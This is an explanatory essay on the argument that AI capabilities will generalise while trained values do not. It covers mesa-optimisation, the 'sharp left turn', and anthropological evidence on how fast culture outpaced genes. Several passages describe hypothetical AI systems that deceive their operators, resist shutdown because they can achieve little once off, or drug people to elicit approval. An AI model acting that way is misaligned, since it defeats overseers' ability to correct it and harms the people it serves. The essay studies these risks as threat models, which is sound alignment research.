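# Gene-culture coevolution and the claim that AI capabilities will outrun trained values

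## What is the argument from human evolution?

The argument from human evolution, used in AI safety research, draws on the history of our species to predict that as AI systems grow more capable, their abilities will carry over to new situations but the values developers tried to train into them will not. The standard example is contraception. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, which spread traits such as a liking for sex. Modern humans still like sex, but they have also learned how reproduction works, and many use that knowledge to have sex without having children.

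The argument's best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They combine it with other premises and expect that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Their case draws on evolutionary biology, machine learning and the study of culture. Here, a capability is something that a person or AI system can bring about, and a value is something that a person or AI system pursues or avoids for its own sake.

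### Selection, drives and culture

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants become more common because their bearers leave more offspring. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, credits it with the adaptive features of living things and notes that most people understand it very poorly. Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*, warns against two misreadings that matter for the argument about AI, which are equating selection with survival and imagining that it thinks or plans. Selection is a difference in reproductive success, for which survival is only a precondition. When a mutation helps bacteria digest lactose in a place where lactose is plentiful, the bacteria that carry it out-reproduce the others without any thought or plan, so a phrase like "evolution's goal" is shorthand.

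The usual measure of evolutionary success is inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well genes spread through their bearer's own offspring and through relatives who share them. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a gene that leads its bearer to help a sibling can spread even if the bearer has fewer children as a result. Very few organisms could calculate any of this. Organisms instead have innate drives, which are motivations with an inherited basis, such as hunger, pain avoidance or the wish for status.

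Humans also inherit a good deal without genes, through social learning, which means learning from others by watching them, copying them or being taught by them. When each generation adds to what it learned this way, the result is cumulative culture, knowledge that no one person could have invented, such as how to design a moon rocket. People copy some ideas and practices more than others, and cultural evolution is the resulting change in how common they are.

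In gene-culture coevolution, genes shape culture and culture changes which genes selection favours. For example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood became an advantage among peoples who kept cattle and drank the milk, so those genes spread. Culture can also change people's motives, through what psychologists call norm internalisation. A child who shares food because adults insist on it may grow into an adult who wants to share, even without reward or threat.

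### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how training changes them. The network receives an input and produces an output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts each weight slightly according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable. This procedure is called gradient descent. If L(w) is the network's error with weights w, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) measures how steeply the error rises with each weight and η is a small number that sets the step size.

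Training has two main stages, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in both. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of mostly human text. Much of a model's intelligence seems to come from this stage, as Spencer Greenberg remarks when interviewing Soares in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). But a model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward signal. In one common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers also reward newer models when a long chain of reasoning ends in the right solution to a mathematical problem.

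Natural selection and gradient descent are broadly similar. Each is a slow outer loop that shapes a learner, which then does its own, faster learning in an inner loop. For humans, the outer loop is genetic change over generations, and the inner loop is the learning people do during their lives, mostly from one another. For a language model, the outer loop is training, and the inner loop is whatever the model works out from the material in its context once its weights are fixed.

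A distribution shift is a change between the conditions of training or selection and the conditions that come later. Moving from a hunter-gatherer camp to a city with pharmacies and fast food is a very large distribution shift. A trait generalises if it keeps working as intended across the shift.

### From an illustration to an argument

The birth-control example is older than the current worry about neural networks. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined creatures who cared only about inclusive genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and would lose all interest in sweets once sweets harmed them. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once their own consumption exceeded their contribution. People are so unlike these creatures that the description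 reads as satire, and the later argument grew out of this contrast.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) brought the argument into the technical literature. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the person who designed it did the searching. If gradient descent produces a network that itself searches through possible plans, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. Developers choose the score that gradient descent uses, but nobody chooses the network's goal, which is whatever goal happened to produce good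 scores during training.

Developers therefore have two separate problems. Outer alignment means getting the training score to match what the developers want, and inner alignment means getting the network's own goal to match the training score. The paper's toy example of inner misalignment is a program that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the program's ability to navigate may generalise while its goal does not, so that it expertly reaches a red object instead of the door.

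The paper uses human evolution as an analogy, with natural selection as the base optimiser, which selects for inclusive genetic fitness. Plants rely on fixed responses, but human brains search for ways to reach goals, so people can do things without precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. Those goals differ from spreading genes, and someone can pursue them skilfully yet have very low fitness. The paper gives the decision not to have children as a "possible example". A footnote describes the comparison as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof (evidence that such a mismatch can happen, but not of how often), and adds that the authors do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

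Three years later, Yudkowsky relied on it much more heavily in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* treats humans as the one known case of an outer loop producing general intelligence, and so as the best guide to what happens when another does. Yudkowsky draws two lessons from this case. The first is that selection on a very exact and very simple target did not give humans that target as a goal. The second is that human behaviour diverged from fitness late. By Yudkowsky's rough dating, farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year take-off and did not cause the divergence. That came afterwards, during a burst of new technology that included contraception, when people had begun to reflect on themselves more and cultural evolution had more influence over them. Many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together.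 Yudkowsky expects a fast gain in AI capabilities to make safety measures fail together in the same way, and adds the general explanation that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values.

In the same year, Soares named this prediction the "sharp left turn", meaning a rapid gain in an AI system's capabilities across many fields, during which its alignment fails. Soares illustrates it with a fictional company whose AI systems behave well in games and simulations. They pursue objectives stated in English, let designated operators remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. Then one system becomes general enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It isn't specifically trained for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Its skills carry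 over to the new fields, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not, and it starts to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so capable systems converge on similar methods. Those methods do not determine a system's goals, and nothing comparable draws it towards the goals of its developers. A capable system has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it can achieve little once it is off. The argument does not require an AI that rewrites itself, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

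This version of the argument is hard to test in advance, as Soares admits. On this view, an AI system's good marks on moral questions count for little. Chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that gives no reason to think that a cleverer chimpanzee would be readier to give up its hunger drive. Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change the prediction, or that AI systems might pass some threshold of capability without a sharp left turn, though Soares cannot specify the threshold beforehand. Soares also mentions, without arguing against it, the reply that humans pulled ahead because they invented culture, and that an AI system built inside an existing culture has no such invention left to make.

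The best-known statement of the argument is chapter four of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its example is mostly food rather than sex. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the chapter, selection never gave humans a desire for calories as such. It favoured individuals who enjoyed the taste of sugar, and once people controlled their surroundings, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Developers likewise cannot install a wish to be helpful and can only reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as people's approval. An AI system with more power than it had in training might find other ways to produce those signs, such as drugging people so that they express happiness.

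The book also cites the peacock's tail, which is a burden when predators are near. The tail is a good example of how hard it is to foresee what selection will produce, but it doesn't show a trait diverging from fitness, because a tail that wins mates raises reproductive success, which is what fitness means. The sweetener sucralose is a clearer example, but a limited one. It shows that a taste can stop indicating nourishment, but it doesn't show that people who like sweeteners have fewer descendants.

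In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares also argues that observing early humans in their ancestral environment could not have shown whether they cared about reproduction itself or about things that happened to go with it. Both theories predict that cleverer humans would have had more children there. The predictions differ only under later conditions. If people cared about reproduction itself, they would compete for places in sperm banks and egg banks as hard as they compete for places at universities. By the same reasoning, an AI system's helpful behavior in training gives little information about why it behaves that way.

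### The four premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped human motives by their effect on inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Culture then raised human capabilities faster than genes could follow.
3. Human values did not keep tracking fitness in the new conditions.
4. Training by gradient descent is like natural selection in the respects that matter.

These premises are supposed to show that an AI system whose capabilities grow far beyond its training conditions will probably not keep the values its developers trained for. The inference is inductive and rests on a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, so the argument's strength depends largely on how well each premise describes that case.

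The claim that values stopped tracking fitness can mean two things. It may mean that people do not have fitness as a goal, which is plainly true but was just as true of their ancestors, who ate because they were hungry. Or it may mean that what people do no longer serves fitness as well as it once did, which needs demographic evidence about births and descendants. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes even the starting point of this second claim, rejecting as misleading the common story in which sex led to offspring until contraception broke the link. The change could also have come about in two ways. Old drives may have met new options, as with sweeteners, or culture may have changed what people want. The first corresponds to an AI system with fixed goals and new capabilities, and the second to a system whose goals shift as it learns.

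In a later essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates a modest claim from a bold one. The modest claim is that humans do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The bold claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Someone can accept the modest claim and still doubt the bold one, since most people do want some of what fitness involves, including children and the welfare of their kin.

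MIRI's *The Problem* concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. MIRI relies on a narrower similarity, which is that gradient descent and selection both find simple solutions that work just well enough, and then build on those step by step. Critics answer that developers, unlike selection, can choose what they train for and correct it as they go. Soares grants that this foresight gives people a better chance than natural selection had, but still finds current proposals unpromising.

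### Two claims in one

The argument combines a claim about speed with a claim about direction. The first is that AI capabilities will at some point rise quickly across many fields at once. The second is that trained values will not follow. Writers on both sides often treat the two claims as one, though either can be true without the other.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that human intelligence rose dramatically but denies that alignment failed. It argues that the rise was an enormous success by natural selection's measure, because there are now vastly more copies of human genes than there would be if humans had remained an unremarkable ape. Someone who agrees can expect AI capabilities to leap and still expect trained values to hold up well enough.

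Trained values can also fail without a leap in ability. The maze program heads for red objects as soon as someone repaints the doors, though its skills have not changed. Soares gives a similar example from current chatbots. When asked in the abstract how to treat a person who shows signs of psychosis, the models answer that they should tell the person to get some sleep, but in long real conversations some of them have encouraged the delusion. Failures like these can appear in systems whose abilities are modest and growing slowly, where developers can notice them one at a time and retrain. Yudkowsky's expectation that many safeguards will fail at once, before anyone can repair them, depends on the leap.

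## How far did culture outpace genes, and why did it take off?

The argument from human evolution holds only if culture raised human capabilities faster than genes could follow. Hardly anyone disputes that it did, but until recently there were almost no measurements. Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, noted in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) that the evidence was anecdotal and that some anecdotes suggested the opposite. For example, Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos Islands change from one year to the next.

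There are good reasons to expect culture to evolve faster than genes. Genetic mutations are random, whereas people usually improve an arrowhead on purpose and can pass on the better version. Genes also pass only from parent to child, which takes a generation, while ideas can spread between unrelated people. But groups often punish members who break with custom, which slows cultural change. How much faster culture evolves was therefore an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what one measures.

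### Artefacts and animal bodies

Perreault took 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature and compared them with 503 rates of change in animal bodies from earlier biological data sets. The artefact rates all concern simple dimensions, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots or the depth of pit houses. The unit is the darwin. If the average size of a trait is x₁ at the start of an interval and x₂ at the end, the rate in darwins is

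|ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt,

where Δt is the length of the interval in millions of years. A trait that changes steadily at one darwin for a million years ends up larger or smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7. Because the formula uses logarithms it measures proportional change, so a longhouse that grows by a tenth counts the same as a beak that grows by a tenth.

Culture has a modest lead in the raw averages, at 4,709 darwins against 3,187. But these averages are hard to interpret because measured rates fall as the interval gets longer. This happens partly because reversals cancel out. If a beak deepens for five years and shrinks back over the next five, yearly measurements show rapid change and a single measurement across the decade shows none. Body parts also tend to stop changing once they reach a size that works, so a longer interval divides the same change by more time. Rates measured over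 short intervals will therefore look faster than rates measured over long ones, even if the same process produced both.

Perreault corrected for this by plotting the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its interval, then fitting one line to the artefacts and another to the animals. The fitted lines give these typical rates, in darwins:

| Interval | Animal bodies | Artefacts | Artefacts ÷ animals |
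|---|---|---|---|
| About one month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1.0 |
| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Over a thousand years, a typical dimension of an artefact changes by about 42 per cent and a typical dimension of an animal by about 6 per cent. The gap widens over longer intervals because animal rates fall more steeply. Artefact rates are proportional to Δt to the power −0.60 and animal rates to Δt to the power −0.79, where Δt is the interval, so each tenfold increase in the interval multiplies the ratio of artefact to animal rates by about 1.6.

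The sixfold lead is probably an underestimate. Archaeologists often cannot tell very rapid cultural change from the arrival of a new population, so the fastest cases tend to be missing from the data. The animal rates over very short intervals also come from species that live for only months, and short generations allow more evolution per year. When Perreault recalculated the rates as change per generation, counting 20 years as a human generation, artefacts changed faster than animal bodies over every interval.

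The choice of generation time became the main point of dispute in 2020, when Lambert, Leroi and colleagues published a study of modern culture that seemed to contradict Perreault's comparison. Their data covered 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. They measured how fast traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the share of novels' text about the English aristocracy changed, and compared these rates with those of Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. Biologists had originally picked these animals hoping to see them evolve within decades. The songs, cars, novels and articles changed at about the same pace as the animals.

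Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, thinks this happens because people like a moderate amount of novelty. Guitar rock sounds fresh when the charts have lacked it for a while, so musicians bring it back, and then listeners tire of it again. As a result, music can change a lot from year to year but end up changing very little over fifty years.

Perreault replied, in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), that the animals have generations of about one year, so the useful comparison is with the pace expected of a species with generations as long as ours. Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural objects in the study change faster than human biology, but defended the comparison with animals by treating later songs as a song's offspring, arriving about a year after it. Leroi's approach may be right for studying pop music, but Perreault's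 is the relevant one for the argument about human values, because the issue there is whether human genes could keep up with human culture. Leroi's team also had no data on computers or mobile phones, which Leroi expects would have changed much faster than any animal.

Neither study measures capability. Thinner walls don't necessarily make a pot better, and a shift in novels from aristocrats to grief doesn't give readers new abilities. Perreault also warns that the 2012 results may not apply to social norms or political institutions, which are more closely related to what people want than the width of an arrowhead is.

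### The spread across the globe

A later paper, Perreault's *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), comes closer to measuring what people became able to do, because it concerns the variety of places where a lineage can live. An Arctic coast and a tropical forest pose very different problems, and a species that lives in both must somehow have solved the problems of each.

ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* (2026) describes how Perreault compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. Perreault then modeled how the size of a group's range relates to three signs of how much the group has evolved: its age, its number of species and the spread of its body sizes. The model was used to estimate the values that would go with a range as large as the human one. An average mammal lineage would have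 needed about 88 million years to reach a range that large and, as Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reports, would have split into some 2,200 species on the way. Humans took about 300,000 years and remained one species, with less genetic diversity than some single populations of chimpanzees.

The last step was to compare the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human cultural groups. Humans live almost everywhere, but hunters from the Kalahari might not survive long in Greenland, nor Inuit hunters in the Kalahari. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures*, an earlier analysis, found that the range of a mammal species is on average nearly 250 times larger than the territory of a group that shares a language. People have therefore spread across the planet as thousands of locally specialized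 groups that differ in what they have learned but hardly at all in their genes.

The figure of 88 million years is for an average mammal, and individual lineages can differ widely from it. The grey wolf, a single species, covers half as much land as humans do. The ratio of about 300 also depends on the starting date. Humans spent most of their 300,000 years in Africa. In The New York Times (2025), the evolutionary ecologist Andrea Manica describes people learning to live in a much wider range of environments from about 70,000 years ago, some 20,000 years before the main migration out of Africa. Counting only the last 70,000 years raises the ratio to more than 1,200.

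Perreault's calculation is much better evidence of the size of the difference than of its cause. Alex Mesoudi, a cultural evolution researcher at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the decisive ingredient might be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some combination. Humans differ from other mammals in all of these respects, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each.

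### Pope's bottleneck

One explanation of the take-off, from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, requires no jump in individual intelligence. It appears in the essay *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, which won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. The members of each generation learn throughout their lives, which adds up to many billions of small adjustments in their brains, but everything they learned is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only a slight change in the mix of genes, because some animals had more offspring than others. The species therefore accumulates information very slowly, even though its members learn very quickly.

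Humans pass some of what they learn to the next generation through culture. Children learn from better material than their parents had, add a little, and pass it on. On Pope's account, no other change is needed to explain the takeoff. Brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, but this made little difference while what each individual learned was lost at death. Once learning could accumulate, progress no longer depended on the speed of genetic change.

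Pope supports this with a rough calculation. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes about

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion

updates in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Suppose further that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. That still leaves roughly 120,000 updates for each update by selection, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

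This estimate shows how large the effect could be, but it isn't a measurement. Nobody has counted the brain's updates, and the fraction of one in 10,000 is a guess that Pope chose because it seemed cautious. The result is proportional to that fraction. If one part in ten million survived, culture would be about 120 times faster, and if one part in a billion did, it would be hardly faster. These smaller fractions aren't absurd, because most of what people learn is either private, such as where they left their shoes, or something their parents already knew, such as how to walk.

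The calculation also assumes that an update in one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, and Pope thinks it is probably worth more. But a generation of selection tests many variants at once across a whole population, and there is no obvious way to compare that with a small change in one person's synapses. Perreault's figures can't check the estimate either, because they measure things like pot walls and geographic ranges, not the value of an update. They do show that a very large difference in the number of updates need not produce an equally large difference in observable change.

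Pope's case depends more on why culture took off than on how far it outpaced genes. If the human leap came from removing an unusual bottleneck, it is a poor guide to learning systems without one, and Pope argues that AI training has no bottleneck of comparable size. Whether or not Pope is right about AI, the claim about human history has problems.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, answered Pope in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. He calls Pope's version of evolutionary history "something between 'speculative' and 'wrong'". Animals pass on information in many ways besides their genes. Parents teach, and the young imitate them. Mothers pass on useful microbes, and hormones in the womb prepare offspring for the conditions outside. Beavers leave dams behind. Because offspring gain so much from their parents' experience, ways of passing it on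 have evolved repeatedly.

Imitation is the most important of these for Pope's account, and monkeys seem well equipped for it. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex respond in much the same way when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit interprets these neurons as a high-capacity channel for copying behaviour. If any species that could pass on its learning would benefit enormously, and monkeys had the equipment, it is strange that they didn't start passing on what they learned.

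Pope had already replied to an earlier version of this objection, in the comments under the original essay, that the channels Kulveit lists are "at rough saturation". A young animal that learns from its mother gets a head start, but that head start is the same in every generation. The faster learning within each lifetime adds up across generations only if the channel can carry an ever-growing amount of information.

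Kulveit accepts that animals do not pass on ever more, but doubts that the channel's capacity is what limits them. Perhaps young animals cannot use more, or perhaps learning more is not worth the time and energy. In that case, the take-off began when something else changed the balance. Fire might have done it by reducing the energy people spent on digestion. Symbolic language might have done it by allowing the existing channels to carry far more. Or ideas may have begun to spread from person to person faster than people forgot them, which would have started a second evolutionary process on top of the genetic one. Even a small change of that kind can have a very large effect, as when a virus that infected slightly less than one new person per case begins to infect slightly more than one.

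Kulveit also warns against inferring why culture took off from the abilities of people alive now. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave a battery of cognitive tests to 105 human children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the children did better in only one area, social learning. This result is weaker support for Pope than it looks, because those children descend from thousands of generations of people who already depended on culture, and selection may have made them good at social learning as a result. Kulveit compares this to the evolution of dogs. Chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but that doesn't show that wolves became dogs because their ancestors were unusually tame.

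### What animal cultures can do

Research on animals provides evidence against the claim that what an individual learns is lost when it dies, because some animal traditions have lasted far longer than any individual lives. The review *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years and that capuchin monkeys have used stone tools for more than 3,000.

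Some animals also learn from others what they could not work out alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) trained some bees to open a two-step puzzle box, and other bees then learned how from them. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. Both experiments show that these animals have one of the abilities cumulative culture requires, but they don't show accumulation itself, since the experimenters supplied the skill.

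Bighorn sheep come closer. People wiped out some populations in North America, and others later replaced them with sheep from elsewhere. The newcomers did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations their spring migrations grew longer and they got better at reaching high pastures when the grazing was good. This improvement across generations needs no genetic explanation, but it is limited to one task and ends once the sheep reach the best grass at the best time.

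The most elaborate animal technology may be the termite probe that some chimpanzees in central Africa make from a stick. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) describes up to six steps in making it, including fraying the tip into a brush and trimming the stick to length. Young chimpanzees learn the parts of the skill one by one, and those that master the whole sequence do so between the ages of four and ten.

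In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) review evidence of this kind, along with cases of inheritance through epigenetic marks (chemical changes that affect how genes work) and parents' effects on their young. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why human culture has been so successful. They argue that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Animal traditions concern a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while the subjects of human traditions seem to have no limit. Thomas Morgan, quoted by SciTechDaily, says that human culture "never has to stop", whereas the animal systems run into constraints that halt their development.

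Pope's premise that only genes carry information between generations is false if taken literally. Pope's fallback claim about saturated channels is much stronger, since saturation would produce animal traditions that build up for a while and then stop, as observed. But it doesn't explain why human traditions kept growing where others levelled off. If bees, sheep and chimpanzees can all learn from one another, and some of them can build on what they learn, then the ability to pass on learning did not by itself start the take-off. Morgan and Feldman offer a hypothesis about the kind of thinking that did, but no one yet has more than a hypothesis, so Kulveit's scepticism about the cause looks justified.

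### When tools became cumulative

Stone tools provide another test because they survive for millions of years and archaeologists can work out how they were made. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in each manufacturing sequence. Their sample had 62 sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

Recognising cumulative culture requires knowing how complicated a tool can be without it. Researchers estimated this from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, from experiments in which inexperienced people tried to make stone tools, and from flakes struck off at random. All of these took between one and six steps to make. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), ancient tools stayed within that range from 3.3 million to 1.8 million years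 ago. Over the next 1.2 million years, tools took four to seven steps, barely above that range. After about 600,000 years ago, they took five to 18.

Six hundred thousand years ago is well before our species appeared, and may be before our ancestors split from those of the Neanderthals, who made tools of 9 to 13 steps. Mesoudi points out in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* that ropes, nets and wooden structures could be older still, but would have rotted away. Paige's earlier thesis, which used about 1,200 collections of tools and counted tool types as well as steps, dated the start of cumulative culture to about two million years ago. The date when accumulation sped up was less certain. The best-supported estimates fell within the last million years, but dating errors and the greater number of recent sites could have shifted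 them.

Part of the disagreement is over how much the earliest toolmakers needed to learn from each other. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dated African sites of the Oldowan, the simple flaked tools that first appear about 2.6 million years ago. They found none long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make them. If parents taught their children these skills, the tools grew very little more complex over an immense period of transmission, which is a problem for the view that transmission was the missing ingredient. But a 2022 paper, *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, argues that individuals could have arrived at the earliest techniques without learning them from others. A continuous record would then be expected if people kept reinventing the same techniques,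 and Pope's account would remain tenable.

The delay after 600,000 years ago raises a similar difficulty. If culture had removed the bottleneck by then, people still took more than half a million years to spread beyond the habitats of Africa and southern Eurasia, as measured in Perreault's 2026 study. Pope's defenders can answer that accumulation starts slowly. New techniques often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Paige notes that since the nineteenth century new American patents have increasingly drawn on several earlier ones, and that models of this process produce exponential or faster growth. Such growth looks almost flat for a very long time at first.

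Other researchers think there were further causes. Human numbers and the rate of invention both seem to have risen from about 50,000 years ago, and one proposal is that a lucky mutation made people more creative. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* objects that Neanderthals, a separate lineage, also show signs of a late cultural acceleration. It suggests instead that unusually rapid climate swings during the last ice age favoured a species that could adapt by learning. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats the supposed revolution in Stone Age Europe as a local episode in a continuous process that large social networks had already sped up in Africa.

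Population size could also have produced a threshold. More people can invent and remember more, and better technology feeds more people. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes how this feedback can create two stable states, one with few people and simple culture and another with many people and complex culture. A population could stay in the first state for a very long time, then move to the second quite quickly after a modest push, without any change in people's brains. Kulveit thinks nobody can yet rule out this kind of discontinuity.

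### How sudden was the break?

By the standards of genetic evolution, the human expansion was extremely sudden. In the 300,000 years since our species appeared, or about 15,000 generations of 20 years, people spread across a range that an average mammal lineage would need 88 million years to occupy. Human genes also changed in that time, but no genetic process known in mammals could have produced the expansion that quickly.

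Cultural change was slow for the people living through it. On Perreault's fitted line for artefacts, a typical dimension changes by about 7 per cent in twenty years, and most of the artefacts in that sample come from the last few thousand years, when change was relatively quick. An early human would have used tools very like those of their great-grandparents. Some of the apparent acceleration towards the present comes from how the rates are measured. Archaeologists can date recent objects more precisely, so they measure change over shorter intervals, which gives higher rates. Counts of the steps in toolmaking do not have this particular problem, and they show a long plateau followed by a rise over hundreds of thousands of years.

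Yudkowsky's rough figure of 50,000 years for the human take-off therefore describes a late stage of the process. By then toolmaking had been cumulative for at least half a million years, in more than one human species. The late stage was much faster than what came before, and most resembles the rapid gain across many fields that Soares predicts for AI. Even so, it lasted about 2,500 generations, and it is remarkably fast mainly in comparison with the very slow outer loop of natural selection.

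## What did natural selection put into human minds?

Whether human values failed to generalise depends on what natural selection put into human minds. If it gave people the goal of spreading their genes, then someone who prefers sweeteners to sugar and a career to children has lost that goal. If it gave people only a liking for sweet tastes and an interest in status, then the same person still has both, and only their consequences have changed.

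### Executing adaptations

The usual answer in evolutionary psychology comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped its bearers or their relatives to reproduce. Selection built these mechanisms in the past, and they now produce behaviour without further guidance from selection.

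Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how it suited the body's need for salt and how available salt was in the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages in which humans evolved. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers would instead ask how the salt helps Susan reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides's explanation would work even if the salt had no effect on how many descendants she has.

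Some inherited mechanisms pursue goals, but Tooby and Cosmides think these goals are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They are sure that no mechanism represents fitness as a goal, and they add that such goals are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". This claim seems stronger than their case needs. Someone who has read a little genetics can decide to have as many descendants as possible and plan for it, but nobody can work out which of today's actions will leave the most copies of their genes several generations later.

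An earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), traces the view that organisms pursue fitness to a confusion between evolution and the organism. Evolution involves feedback, which looks a little like goal-seeking, and some mechanisms in the brain really do seek goals, so people can easily mistake the "goal" of evolution for the organism's own. But a person's genes are fixed at conception, and selection could shape them only under earlier conditions. If people's behavior still serves their fitness, other than by coincidence, it does so because the present still resembles the past in the ways that matter to their adaptations. This is a claim about distribution shift, though the paper is about emotions.

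They were arguing against colleagues who expected behaviour to track fitness in present conditions too. Robin Dunbar, for example, had suggested that the variety of animal social systems might come from a single deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". An animal that followed such a rule would have a goal quite close to fitness and keep pursuing it in new surroundings.

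The contrast between executing and maximising can be overstated. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it is sensible to describe it as trying to win. It differs from Susan's taste for salt in what happens when conditions change. A typical chess program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to better ones, so in an unfamiliar position it can find unfamiliar moves that help it win. Her taste for salt involves no comparable estimate of how many descendants she will have. If salt becomes cheap, she may eat more of it, whether or not that does her any good.

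### Sotala's moths

Kaj Sotala goes further and argues that selection favoured particular traits rather than targeting fitness. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours those traits.

Sotala imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and likes light ones. To keep things simple, colour depends mainly on one gene, which has a light and a dark variant, and each moth carries two copies of the gene. There are 36 moths with two light copies, 48 with one of each and 16 with two dark copies, so 120 of the 200 copies, or 60 per cent, are light. The breeder judges by eye and lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the mixed group and half of the last, which makes 36, 36 and 8 moths. If each of them passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives

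light: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400 copies

dark: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600 copies.

The light variant's share has risen from 60 to 67.5 per cent in one generation. A variant's fitness is its number of new copies per old copy, which is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45 for the light variant and 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5 for the dark variant. The average fitness is 8,000 ÷ 200 = 40. A variant's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness, so the light variant's new share is 0.60 × 45 ÷ 40 = 0.675.

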